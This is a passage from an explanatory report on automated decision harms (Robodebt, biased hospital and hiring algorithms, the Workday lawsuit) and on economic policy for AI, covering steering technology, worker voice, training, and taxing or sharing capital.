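Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used an even simpler calculation. Australians on benefits reported their earnings every two weeks, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. From 2015 the government compared these reports with annual income records from the tax office. When the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and treated the average as what the person had earned each fortnight.

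Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and then claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$200 a fortnight. The student earns nothing while claiming, so every payment is correct. But the software averages the earnings over all 26 fortnights. This assigns A$1,000 to each, which would reduce the benefit to A$100, so the software calculates a false debt of A$5,200. Averaging causes no such error for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so the method mostly harmed people with irregular work.

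In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. Automation made it possible to pursue so many people. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, but the new system could send that many letters in a week.

People had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old, and many paid instead. Some appealed and won, and from 2017 members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. But these rulings were private and each settled only one person's case, and the government avoided appealing to a higher level, where a decision would have been public. It cancelled the individual debts and kept using the method until it conceded a court case in November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called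 Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that government lawyers had warned about the legal problem in 2014.

The government refunded the money and agreed in 2020 to pay another A$112 million, less than A$300 per person on average. After the Royal Commission revealed what officials had known, the government agreed in 2025 to pay A$475 million more.

The main lesson of both scandals is that software lets an institution repeat a mistake more times than its appeals system can handle. Neither is evidence about advanced AI. A more accurate model might have accused fewer innocent people, but it would not have changed the Dutch repayment rules or made the Australian government publish the rulings against it.

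Error rates also need to be compared with a baseline. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty International's claim that 90 percent of the cases opened because of one Danish welfare algorithm turned out not to be fraud. If 1 percent of all claimants were committing fraud, random checks would be wrong 99 percent of the time, so the algorithm would find ten times as much fraud per check. Whether nine mistaken investigations for each correct one are acceptable depends on what happens to the people wrongly investigated. Being asked for a document does much less harm than losing a month's income. The algorithm also used nationality, which Amnesty International considers discriminatory regardless of how much fraud it finds.

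### When cost stands in for need

A system can discriminate by race without any information about race, often because it uses a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what people want to know. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software was supposed to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

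Suppose every illness leads to $2,500 of spending on a white patient but only $2,000 on a Black patient, because Black patients find it harder to get care. There are 30 white and 30 Black patients, and in each group ten people have three illnesses, ten have four and ten have five. The programme has 30 places. If it takes the most expensive patients, it admits the 20 white patients with four or five illnesses, but only the ten Black patients with five. Black patients with four illnesses are left out because they cost $8,000 each, compared with $10,000 for white patients with the same number. If the programme chooses by number of illnesses instead, it admits all 20 patients with five. Splitting the remaining ten places evenly between the groups then brings the total to 15 people from each.

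The cost predictions in this example are perfect, so making them more accurate would not help. The mistake was to predict cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in the records of about 50,000 patients. Hospitals spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. When the researchers trained a model to predict illnesses instead of cost, the Black share of the highest-scoring patients rose from 14 to 27 percent. They then worked with the manufacturer to test a model that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

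Illness counts are also a proxy, since they leave out undiagnosed diseases, which are probably more common among people who rarely see a doctor. The corrected version may therefore still underestimate the needs of patients with the least access to care.

### Audits of language models that judge applicants

Employers' past choices can be a bad proxy for merit in the same way. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that was trained on ten years of mostly male hiring and had learned to mark down applicants from women's colleges, according to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*. Large language models learn from far more varied text, so the direction of their bias is harder to predict. Researchers test them by changing the name on a CV while keeping the qualifications the same.

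*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports how five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but Black men lower scores than white men. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a person's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

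In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman with equivalent CVs for jobs in 70 occupations. The models chose the woman 57 percent of the time and the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5 percent of the time, so the order of the CVs mattered more than the candidate's sex.

The results for race conflict. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name and culture, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent. Yet in a 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, models that match CVs to job descriptions favoured white-sounding names in 85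 percent of tests and female names in only 11 percent.

One likely reason is that these are different kinds of model. Matching models measure how similar two texts are, whereas companies train chatbots to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, which may make some of them overcorrect. The prompts and cut-offs also differ. An employer therefore can't assume that a tool is fair because a similar one passed an audit, especially since newer models have replaced most of those tested.

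There is less evidence on age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT write and then rate tens of thousands of CVs. In the CVs it wrote, women were younger and less experienced than men, and it gave its highest ratings to older men. An audit that measured only the average effect of age could miss this disadvantage for older women.

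AI may also favour people who use AI. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that models preferred CVs they had written. In their simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Simple changes more than halved the bias.

The biases in the chatbot audits are not obviously larger than those of human recruiters. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of a reply by about 2 percentage points. But different recruiters make different mistakes, while many employers may use the same model. If five employers each reject a fifth of good applicants at random, all five reject only one good applicant in 3,125. If they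 all use a model that rejects the same fifth of good applicants each time, all five reject one in five.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important court case on such tools concerns Workday, an American company that supplies software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections, some within hours of his application. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm, Mobley says the software could have detected his race, age and disability through proxies such as a historically Black college, a graduation year and the results of personality tests. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools make no hiring decisions and aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That doesn't rule out proxies, since the hospital software had no information about race either.

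The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others, to proceed. The judge also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could plausibly count as the employers' agent, because the employers may have delegated part of the screening to Workday (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). If that view prevails, the seller of a hiring tool could be liable as well as the employer.

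In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs had to meet only a "low bar" for this. More than 15,000 people have since joined. On September 14, 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says could cover millions of applicants. On November 10 Workday opposed this request and asked the judge to break up the age collective. A hearing on both requests is due on March 9, 2027.

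No court has decided whether the tools discriminated. Workday's arguments, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how hard that may be to prove. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that applicants report the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. These are one side's claims, but missing ages would be a problem for any applicant, since nobody can measure age bias without them. The law is also unsettled. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims.

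### Evidence that machines can choose more fairly

A person rejected by a biased recruiter has even less to inspect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an algorithm's designers have to specify what it predicts and which data it uses, and that investigators can rerun it with one detail changed. Investigators can't rerun a recruiter's decision this way, and the recruiter may not even know why one candidate seemed better.

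The hospital study supports the argument that an algorithm is easier to inspect than a mind, because researchers found the cause of the bias and corrected it. But this is true only if somebody has the right to inspect the algorithm. The researchers had the scores, the medical records and the costs, while the Dutch parents couldn't see their own files.

Some algorithms would also make better decisions than people do. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of New York defendants to train an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court if released before trial. In their simulation, following the algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 percent and reduced racial disparities, with no increase in crime. Courts didn't use it, so the study can't show how judges would have responded to its advice.

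In hiring, the result depends on the goal designers set for the algorithm. Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this in *Hiring as Exploration* with data from a large American company. An algorithm that looked for people similar to successful past applicants chose better candidates than the company's recruiters did, but far fewer Black and Hispanic candidates. A second version gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain because the company had seen few people like them. It chose a group that was both better and more diverse than the recruiters' picks.

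In the largest real-world trial, Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to be interviewed by a human recruiter, by an AI voice agent, or by whichever of the two they chose. Human recruiters made every final decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers and were 17 percent more likely to still be in the job after a month. They also reported sex discrimination about half as often. Of the applicants given a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. This is strong evidence that AI can conduct a standard interview well, but it doesn't show that AI should make the hiring decision.

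### Notice, appeal, audits and liability

People can't challenge a system they don't know about, so every other protection depends on notice. To be useful, the notice has to include the facts that counted against them. The Dutch parents knew their payments had stopped, but not which document was missing.

Robodebt shows that a right to appeal is not enough if each appeal helps only one person. The law could require an agency that loses an appeal to publish the ruling and recheck everyone else it treated the same way. It could also require the agency to prove a debt before collecting it. Both rules would have helped with Robodebt, even though its calculation was simple enough to do by hand.

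Many laws rely on a human reviewer instead, but reviewers may simply follow the AI's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI or with unbiased AI, they chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. When the AI was severely biased, they chose the group its recommendations favored up to 90 percent of the time.

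Audits work only if they test for the relevant bias and someone enforces them. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias by race and sex, but not by age, so these audits could not have settled the main claim against Workday. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But the city found only one violation among 32 companies, and when the state comptroller's auditors re-examined the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations.

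Liability gives companies a reason to look for bias before anyone complains. Mills reports that employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim since October 2026. Such a rule helps only applicants who can show that discrimination probably occurred, which again requires data.

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these protections. It classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits as high-risk, and requires their makers to check the data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028.

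Supporters of the delay say the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready, so companies would have had to guess what the law required, which is hardest for small firms without large legal departments. Critics reply that people will face these systems without the promised protection for another 16 months. More than a hundred civil society groups called the broader package of changes "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The delay may also have a lasting effect, because private companies' systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly.

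In the meantime, EU data protection law lets people contest important decisions that a computer makes alone, and in 2023 the EU's highest court extended this right to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. But in the Dutch case an official reviewed the high-risk applications, so the government could have argued that the computer had not made the decisions alone.

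## How earlier technologies divided their gains, and whether AI can be steered

Rules on audits and appeals apply to systems that companies or governments already use. Some economists also want to influence which systems companies build. They base their case partly on the history of who gained from steam power and computers.

### Wages in Britain's industrial revolution

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, later co-author of the Communist Manifesto, described English factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, largely agrees. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Wages had nearly caught up by 1900, but someone who started work as a child in 1780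 would have been old or dead by the time wages began to grow faster, around 1840.

In Allen's figures, the labour share fell from about 60 percent in the late 18th century to about 50 percent in the mid-19th, then recovered by 1900. Capital's share rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects Allen's calculation of output and lists several rival estimates of wages.

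| | Growth from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Allen's method corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

If Gregory Clark's figures are right, workers' pay kept up with output all along. Allen finds them unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

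Crafts uses Allen's wage series but denies that the labour share fell in the first half of the 19th century. The labour share can stay the same even when output grows much faster than what wages can buy. Suppose a mill worker makes 40 percent more cloth, the price of cloth falls by 20 percent and the price of food stays the same. The worker's output is then worth 12 percent more (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). If pay also rises by 12 percent, the worker's share of that value hasn't changed, but the worker can buy only 12 percent more food. The rest of the gain goes to people who buy cloth.

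Many of those customers lived abroad. The price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by 44 percent between 1801 and 1840. After allowing for such price changes, Crafts estimates that the labour share rose from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44 percent. The profit share rose in both accounts, but Crafts finds that over the long run this came at the expense of landowners.

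### Why pay eventually rose

Allen attributes the delay to a shortage of capital. New inventions required machines and factories, so the return on capital rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent. Owners invested much of their profit, and once there was enough capital to use the inventions fully, wages rose in line with output. On this account, the early inequality helped fund the investment that later raised wages.

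Other explanations are food prices and population growth. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Cheap American wheat raised real wages after 1870. Britain's population was also growing about three times as fast as before. Crafts calculates that if wages had still responded to population growth as they did in earlier times, they would have fallen by about 25 percent in real terms by 1820, so even a small rise was a good result.

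Acemoglu argues in *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI* that workers gained because political reformers made Britain more democratic, legalized trade unions and changed the direction of technology.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. Allen finds that real wages were flat from 1800 to 1830, grew by 0.86 percent a year over the next 30 years and then by 1.61 percent a year until 1900. Parliament gave many working men in towns the vote in 1867 and unions secure legal status in 1871, too late to have started the rise. These reforms could help explain why wages then grew faster than output. But Allen's model reproduces both the flat wages and the later growth without any change in the law, so Britain is not clear evidence that institutions determined who gained.

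### Computers in countries with different rules

Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure how much automation changed American pay in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They grouped workers by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated the share of each group's work that machines had taken over. Automation accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in pay between these groups from 1980 to 2016. The groups that lost the most had specialized in routine work in industries that automated quickly.

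That figure doesn't show that computers were bound to have this effect. Western Europe bought computers too, but inequality rose less there. According to the *World Inequality Report 2018*, the richest 1 percent received about 10 percent of income in both Western Europe and the United States in 1980. By 2016 their share was 12 percent in Western Europe and 20 percent in the United States. The report attributes the American rise partly to very unequal education and a tax system that had become less progressive.

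Wage gaps also diverged between the United States and France. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, an American at the 90th percentile of pay earned a little under four times as much as one at the 10th percentile around 1980, and about five times as much by the mid-2010s. In France the ratio stayed at roughly three.

Economists disagree about how much the top 1 percent's share of American income has risen. Gerald Auten and David Splinter make different assumptions about income missing from tax returns and find a much smaller increase.

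Even if the figures are right, they can't isolate the effect of any one institution. France has a higher minimum wage, union agreements that cover more workers, and higher taxes than the United States, and any of these might explain the difference. The countries also differ in their exposure to Chinese imports and the size of their financial industries. And French firms may have used computers differently because French labour was more expensive, in which case the two countries did not really adopt the same technology.

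Industrial robots allow a closer comparison because researchers can count them. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that each additional robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found no effect on total employment in German regions that used many robots. Most factory workers stayed with their employer, many of them in a new occupation.

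But German factories hired fewer young people, and labour's share of income fell in the regions most exposed to robots. German institutions may have protected people who already had jobs without protecting newcomers or the labour share. Germany's strength in car exports could also explain some of the difference in employment.

The economist Tyler Cowen questions whether automation lowers the labour share at all. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), he cites a study of France up to 2019 that found no such effect. Acemoglu replies that the evidence from firms and industries is clear, while national figures also reflect other changes, such as the growth of new kinds of work. He says that about 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans do now is related to these new tasks, and attributes much of the postwar rise in wages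 to them.

### The case for steering AI

In the 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people's choices determine whether technology helps workers. The question for AI is why companies would choose tools that don't help workers if tools that do are also profitable.

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) criticises the goal of building AI that imitates people. Many researchers have pursued that goal since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether its answers could pass for a human's. The trap is that as machines become better substitutes for workers, workers lose the bargaining power to insist on a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate. His remedies include taxing labour and capital more evenly and judging AI by what people and machines can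 do together that neither could do alone.

Acemoglu and colleagues add that a firm may automate even when this makes it less productive. Suppose skilled workers produce goods worth 100 and receive 70 because nobody else can do their job, leaving 30 for the owners. A new tool then lets the firm replace them with cheaper staff. Output falls to 95 and wages to 55, so the owners now keep 40.

Expectations can also limit the choice of tools. According to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on ‘pro-worker’ systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), Acemoglu argues that businesses plan for automation because they expect technology companies to offer nothing else, and that those companies build automation tools because they see no demand from businesses for other kinds.

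Some tools that help workers already exist. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, which puts couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024 one delivery company added a chatbot that converts speech to text and text to speech. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that found the chatbot closed the gap in customer reviews between couriers with hearing impairments and other couriers. The study also found that couriers with hearing impairments then outperformed the rest, probably because they had more experience.

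There is less evidence for other examples. The equipment maker Schneider Electric has a tool that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults. It reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on how it affects their wages.

### What governments could do

Acemoglu made the most recent version of the argument in July 2026, in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*. The magazine is itself funded by a large AI developer, Microsoft AI, according to The Library Project's *The Humanist Review of AI, Issue 01*. 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay, lists four policies:

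- Equal tax rates on labour and capital, so that firms have less reason to replace people.
- Subsidies for projects that demonstrate tools for workers.
- A tax on digital advertising, to weaken the dominant companies and make room for other business models.
- A market for high-quality data, so that experts can sell what they know to developers.

Acemoglu and colleagues set out nine policy directions in February. They start with health care and education, because the government already pays for much of both. Public insurance covered 43 percent of America's $4.9 trillion health spending in 2023, and taxpayers fund 92 percent of spending on schools. For example, Medicare, the public insurer for older people, could pay for more care by nurse practitioners who use AI.

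The United States has used public money this way before. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalized those that didn't, their use rose from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. This shows that a government can get a technology adopted quickly, but not that doctors and nurses were better off.

Research grants are a weaker way to steer AI. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. The World Bank expects five American companies to spend more than 250 times that annual amount on infrastructure in 2026. Grants could still matter for neglected subjects, such as how to design AI that improves people's decisions.

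### Objections to steering

The same tool can help some workers and hurt others. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) respond to Brynjolfsson by questioning the distinction between automating work and augmenting people. In ride-hailing, navigation software automated a skill that taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, which allowed many more people to drive for a living. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their pay fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average. A policy that favoured existing drivers would have kept out the newcomers.

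Gans, in *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, objects to the definition itself. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. But the price of expertise falls as it spreads, as Autor himself acknowledges. Universal schooling reduced the premium people once earned for being able to read, yet hardly anyone would call it bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that only technologies that create new tasks clearly meet their definition, but say others can still be good for society.

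Officials would also struggle to predict a tool's effects. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners, many of them disabled, through their work and checks the results. They suspect it differs little technically from the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They call the cleaning assistant potentially pro-worker because its designers want to give cleaners more independence, but admit that employers might profit more from using it to control them.

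On *Conversations with Tyler*, Cowen asked Acemoglu whether a regulator would have to inspect how each company uses AI. Acemoglu said that no regulator should decide which AI is pro-worker or ban the rest. He sees the main task as changing what technology companies aspire to, with public policy in a supporting role.

This answers Cowen's objection but weakens the proposal. If companies profit from replacing workers, an appeal to their aspirations may not stop them. From the left, Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against attacks in The Economist but finds the proposals too vague. Gans complains that none of the policies is obviously linked to a market failure that holds back certain types of AI. That criticism seems fair for building AI expertise in government, but less so for tax rates that favour machines over people.

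AI agents that can do many kinds of work may be harder to steer toward helping workers rather than replacing them. A company that makes a tool for electricians has to decide what electricians need, but the same general-purpose agent can advise an electrician or replace a clerk. Acemoglu would prefer more specialized models trained on high-quality data, and sees more of them in China than in the United States.

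Acemoglu also argues that replacing people completely requires much more reliability than helping them. If a speech recognition program gets 99 percent of words right, its user still has to check every email for errors. In 2024 he estimated that AI could automate tasks making up about 20 percent of the economy's work, but that firms would automate only a quarter of these within ten years, or 5 percent of all work. Models have since improved faster than he expected, and he would now raise the estimate, though not radically. This part of the argument gets weaker as agents become more reliable, because companies will have less need for people to check their work.

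The last objection is that steering could make a country poorer. Cowen credits automation with spreading prosperity since the industrial revolution. Acemoglu doesn't oppose automation and thinks it especially useful where workers are scarce. In recent research with Autor and others, he found that having fewer young people leads to innovation that raises income per person. Acemoglu worries about too much automation and too few new tasks, but nobody has shown how to measure the right balance.

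In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) raises a related concern that Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe uses would impose top-down limits that discourage experiments and leave discovery to a few organizations. Acemoglu thinks a democratic society should decide the direction of such an important technology itself instead of leaving it to experts.

### Giving workers a say

Workers may be better placed than officials to judge whether a tool helps them, because they see how their employer uses it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a call-centre company in Colombia that uses AI to analyse video from employees' homes and sends managers screenshots of people eating at their desks or looking at their phones. Close surveillance can also lower pay, because managers have less need to reward effort they can enforce.

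In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. An employer that wants to monitor staff with new technology needs the council's agreement or a ruling from an arbitration panel. Since 2021 councils have also been able to bring in an outside expert when an employer introduces AI. These rights give workers influence over individual uses of AI. Acemoglu and colleagues think that whether a tool is helpful or harmful often depends on how it is used.

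Giving workers a say in company decisions doesn't necessarily raise their share of income. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) tested this using a German reform that ended workers' right to a third of board seats in companies founded after August 1994. Slightly older companies had to keep the seats. Wages and the labour share were no different in companies with worker directors, and investment was, if anything, higher. The study suggests that these seats cost owners little but also do little to raise pay. It doesn't cover works councils, and a third of the seats is too few to outvote shareholders.

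Unions can negotiate rules about AI into their contracts. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, Hollywood screenwriters won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating AI's output as a writer's work when deciding credit and pay. Studios also had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. The contract protected pay and credit for each script, but did not require studios to order as many scripts as before.

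American dockworkers went further with their union's current contract with East and Gulf Coast ports, which combines a 62 percent pay rise over six years with limits on automation. The members clearly gain, but if the limits make ports less efficient, importers and their customers pay more, and people who might have found work in a faster-growing trade lose out. No trial has compared similar workplaces with and without contract terms on AI, so the size of these effects is unknown.

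### Trials of job training

Training could help workers move from tasks that AI takes over to work that still needs people. Researchers have tested it more rigorously than most other policies in this debate, by randomly choosing which applicants were offered places.

General training has a poor record. In a trial of the main US federal job programmes in 28 areas, people who could get funding for training earned no more after 30 months than people who could get only help finding a job.

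Programmes that prepare people for particular industries have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed trials in which low-paid Americans trained for jobs in fields such as information technology and health care. Earnings rose by between a little over 10 percent and about a third, mainly because participants got better-paid jobs. One group of these programmes, WorkAdvance, cost roughly $5,000 to $7,000 per person.

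Year Up, which gives young adults months of classes and an internship, cost about $28,000 per person. It raised earnings by around $7,000 to $8,000 a year, so the gains exceeded the cost after about four years.

These programmes screen applicants for motivation and basic skills, so the results may not extend to everyone who loses a job. Some trainees may also have taken jobs that would have gone to other people. A trial of job-search help for young graduates in France found that part of the benefit was offset by lower employment among graduates who hadn't received the help.

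The American trials also took place before employers had generative AI. Several of the successful programmes trained people for entry-level computer support, much of which AI can now do. Training for a specific industry works only while that industry is hiring beginners, so programmes may have to change their courses faster than researchers can test them.

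## Models and trials of taxes, transfers and shared ownership

Training can raise people's pay only while employers still need their work. If income moves from workers to the owners of machines, governments could tax the owners or give everyone else a share of the machines. Economists have modelled many ways to do this, but the practical evidence comes mostly from cash payments and oil funds unrelated to AI.

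### What each policy taxes or shares

The main taxes under discussion fall on different things:

- A capital income tax takes part of what owners receive each year, such as dividends, rent and gains from selling shares.
- A wealth tax takes a percentage of what people own, whether or not it earned anything that year.
- Robot and compute taxes apply to particular machines, such as factory robots or the chips in data centres.
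- A token tax applies to the use of AI models, which companies often measure and charge for in tokens, or short pieces of text.

A government could pay out the money as a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of income-producing assets and the returns on them. A public wealth fund owns assets on behalf of citizens and either pays them dividends or contributes to the government's budget.

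Growiec and colleagues compare these policies under their three scenarios, in which AI remains a tool, automates some essential tasks or automates all of them. In all three, universal basic capital reduces inequality the most, followed by a capital tax that pays for a basic income, then taxes on consumption, land and energy, and finally a token tax, which has no lasting effect.

The token tax comes last because Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to eventually earn almost nothing. The next table shows how much revenue a 25 percent tax would raise per 100 units of output in the earlier example, where physical capital initially receives 40 percent of income and AI software 10 percent.

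| | Start | AI as a tool | Full automation, hardware keeps pace with thinking | Full automation, hardware only triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on physical capital | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Tax on AI software | 2.5 | under 0.3 | 10 | 7 |

If AI remains a tool, the token tax soon raises almost nothing. Under full automation, the case against the tax is weaker, because income from software disappears only if hardware keeps falling further behind software. In practice, a token tax would also fall on some of the income from hardware, since the price of using a model has to cover chips and electricity. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that a token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run, because so few people own the leading AI companies.

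Universal basic capital comes first even though it needn't pay people more. If everyone held an equal share of a quarter of the physical capital, each person would receive the same 10 as from a 25 percent tax. But the payment from shares would grow automatically with the capital, whereas owners who pay a tax can hide income, move it abroad or lobby for a smaller basic income. Sharing ownership would also make wealth more equal, not only income. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again.

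Two other proposals in their survey are meant to make evasion harder. Under one, large firms would hand part of their stock market value to a public fund, in proportion to their sales in the country, so moving the head office abroad wouldn't reduce what they owe. Under the other, companies would have to buy tradable permits, limited in number, before building robots or data centres, and the state would distribute the revenue to citizens.

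Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how savers and firms respond to policy, so their ranking shows which income a tax can reach but not how much of that income would still exist once they responded to the tax.

### Who pays a tax on capital

Suppose output is 100 per person, and the government taxes capital income at 25 percent and divides the revenue equally among everyone. If investment doesn't change, each person's dividend is 10 when capital's share of income is 40 percent and 17 when it is 68 percent.

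Albrecht argues that the tax would reduce investment. If savers require a certain after-tax return, they will stop replacing machines until the remaining ones earn enough to cover both the tax and that return. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. The table compares the two cases for a worker who owns no capital, with an elasticity of substitution of 2 and no depreciation.

| | Output | Wage | Dividend | Wage plus dividend |
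|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% capital share, no tax | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| With the tax, same investment | 100 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| With the tax, savers insist on their old return | 73 | 51 | 6 | 57 |
| 68% capital share, no tax | 100 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| With the tax, same investment | 100 | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| With the tax, savers insist on their old return | 43 | 21 | 5 | 26 |

If savers behave as Albrecht assumes, the tax eventually leaves workers worse off, even with the dividend. The loss is greater when capital matters more, so the tax could do more damage as AI spreads, even as it seems more attractive.

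Albrecht also says workers lose more when machines can easily replace them, but the example only weakly supports this claim. With an elasticity of 1 and a capital share of 40 percent, the worker would end up with 58 instead of 57.

The last row for each capital share is an extreme case. Machines take years to wear out, and until then workers would gain from the tax. Savers may also accept a lower return. The return they require isn't fixed in Moll and colleagues' model, so owners would probably bear part of the tax. The debate is therefore largely about how much less people would save and how soon, which neither Albrecht nor Growiec and colleagues measure.

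### Taxing unusual profits and spending

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, agree that taxing ordinary returns discourages investment. But some returns are higher than investors require. If investors would build a data centre for a return of 8 percent and it earns 30 percent because it has little competition, the other 22 percentage points are a rent. A government can tax that rent without discouraging investors from building the data centre.

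A cash-flow tax is one way to do this. At a rate of 50 percent, the government in effect pays half the cost of every investment and takes half the proceeds. If a project costs 100 and returns 130, the company puts in 50 and gets back 65, so it still earns 30 percent. If the project returns only 108, the company gets back 54 and still earns 8 percent. The tax gives it no reason to cancel the project in either case.

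In practice, the government would also have to share the losses on failed projects, which is expensive and open to abuse. The government may also treat profits as rent when they are a reward for risk. An AI company's high profits look excessive after it has succeeded, but investors may have backed it only because a success could pay for several failures.

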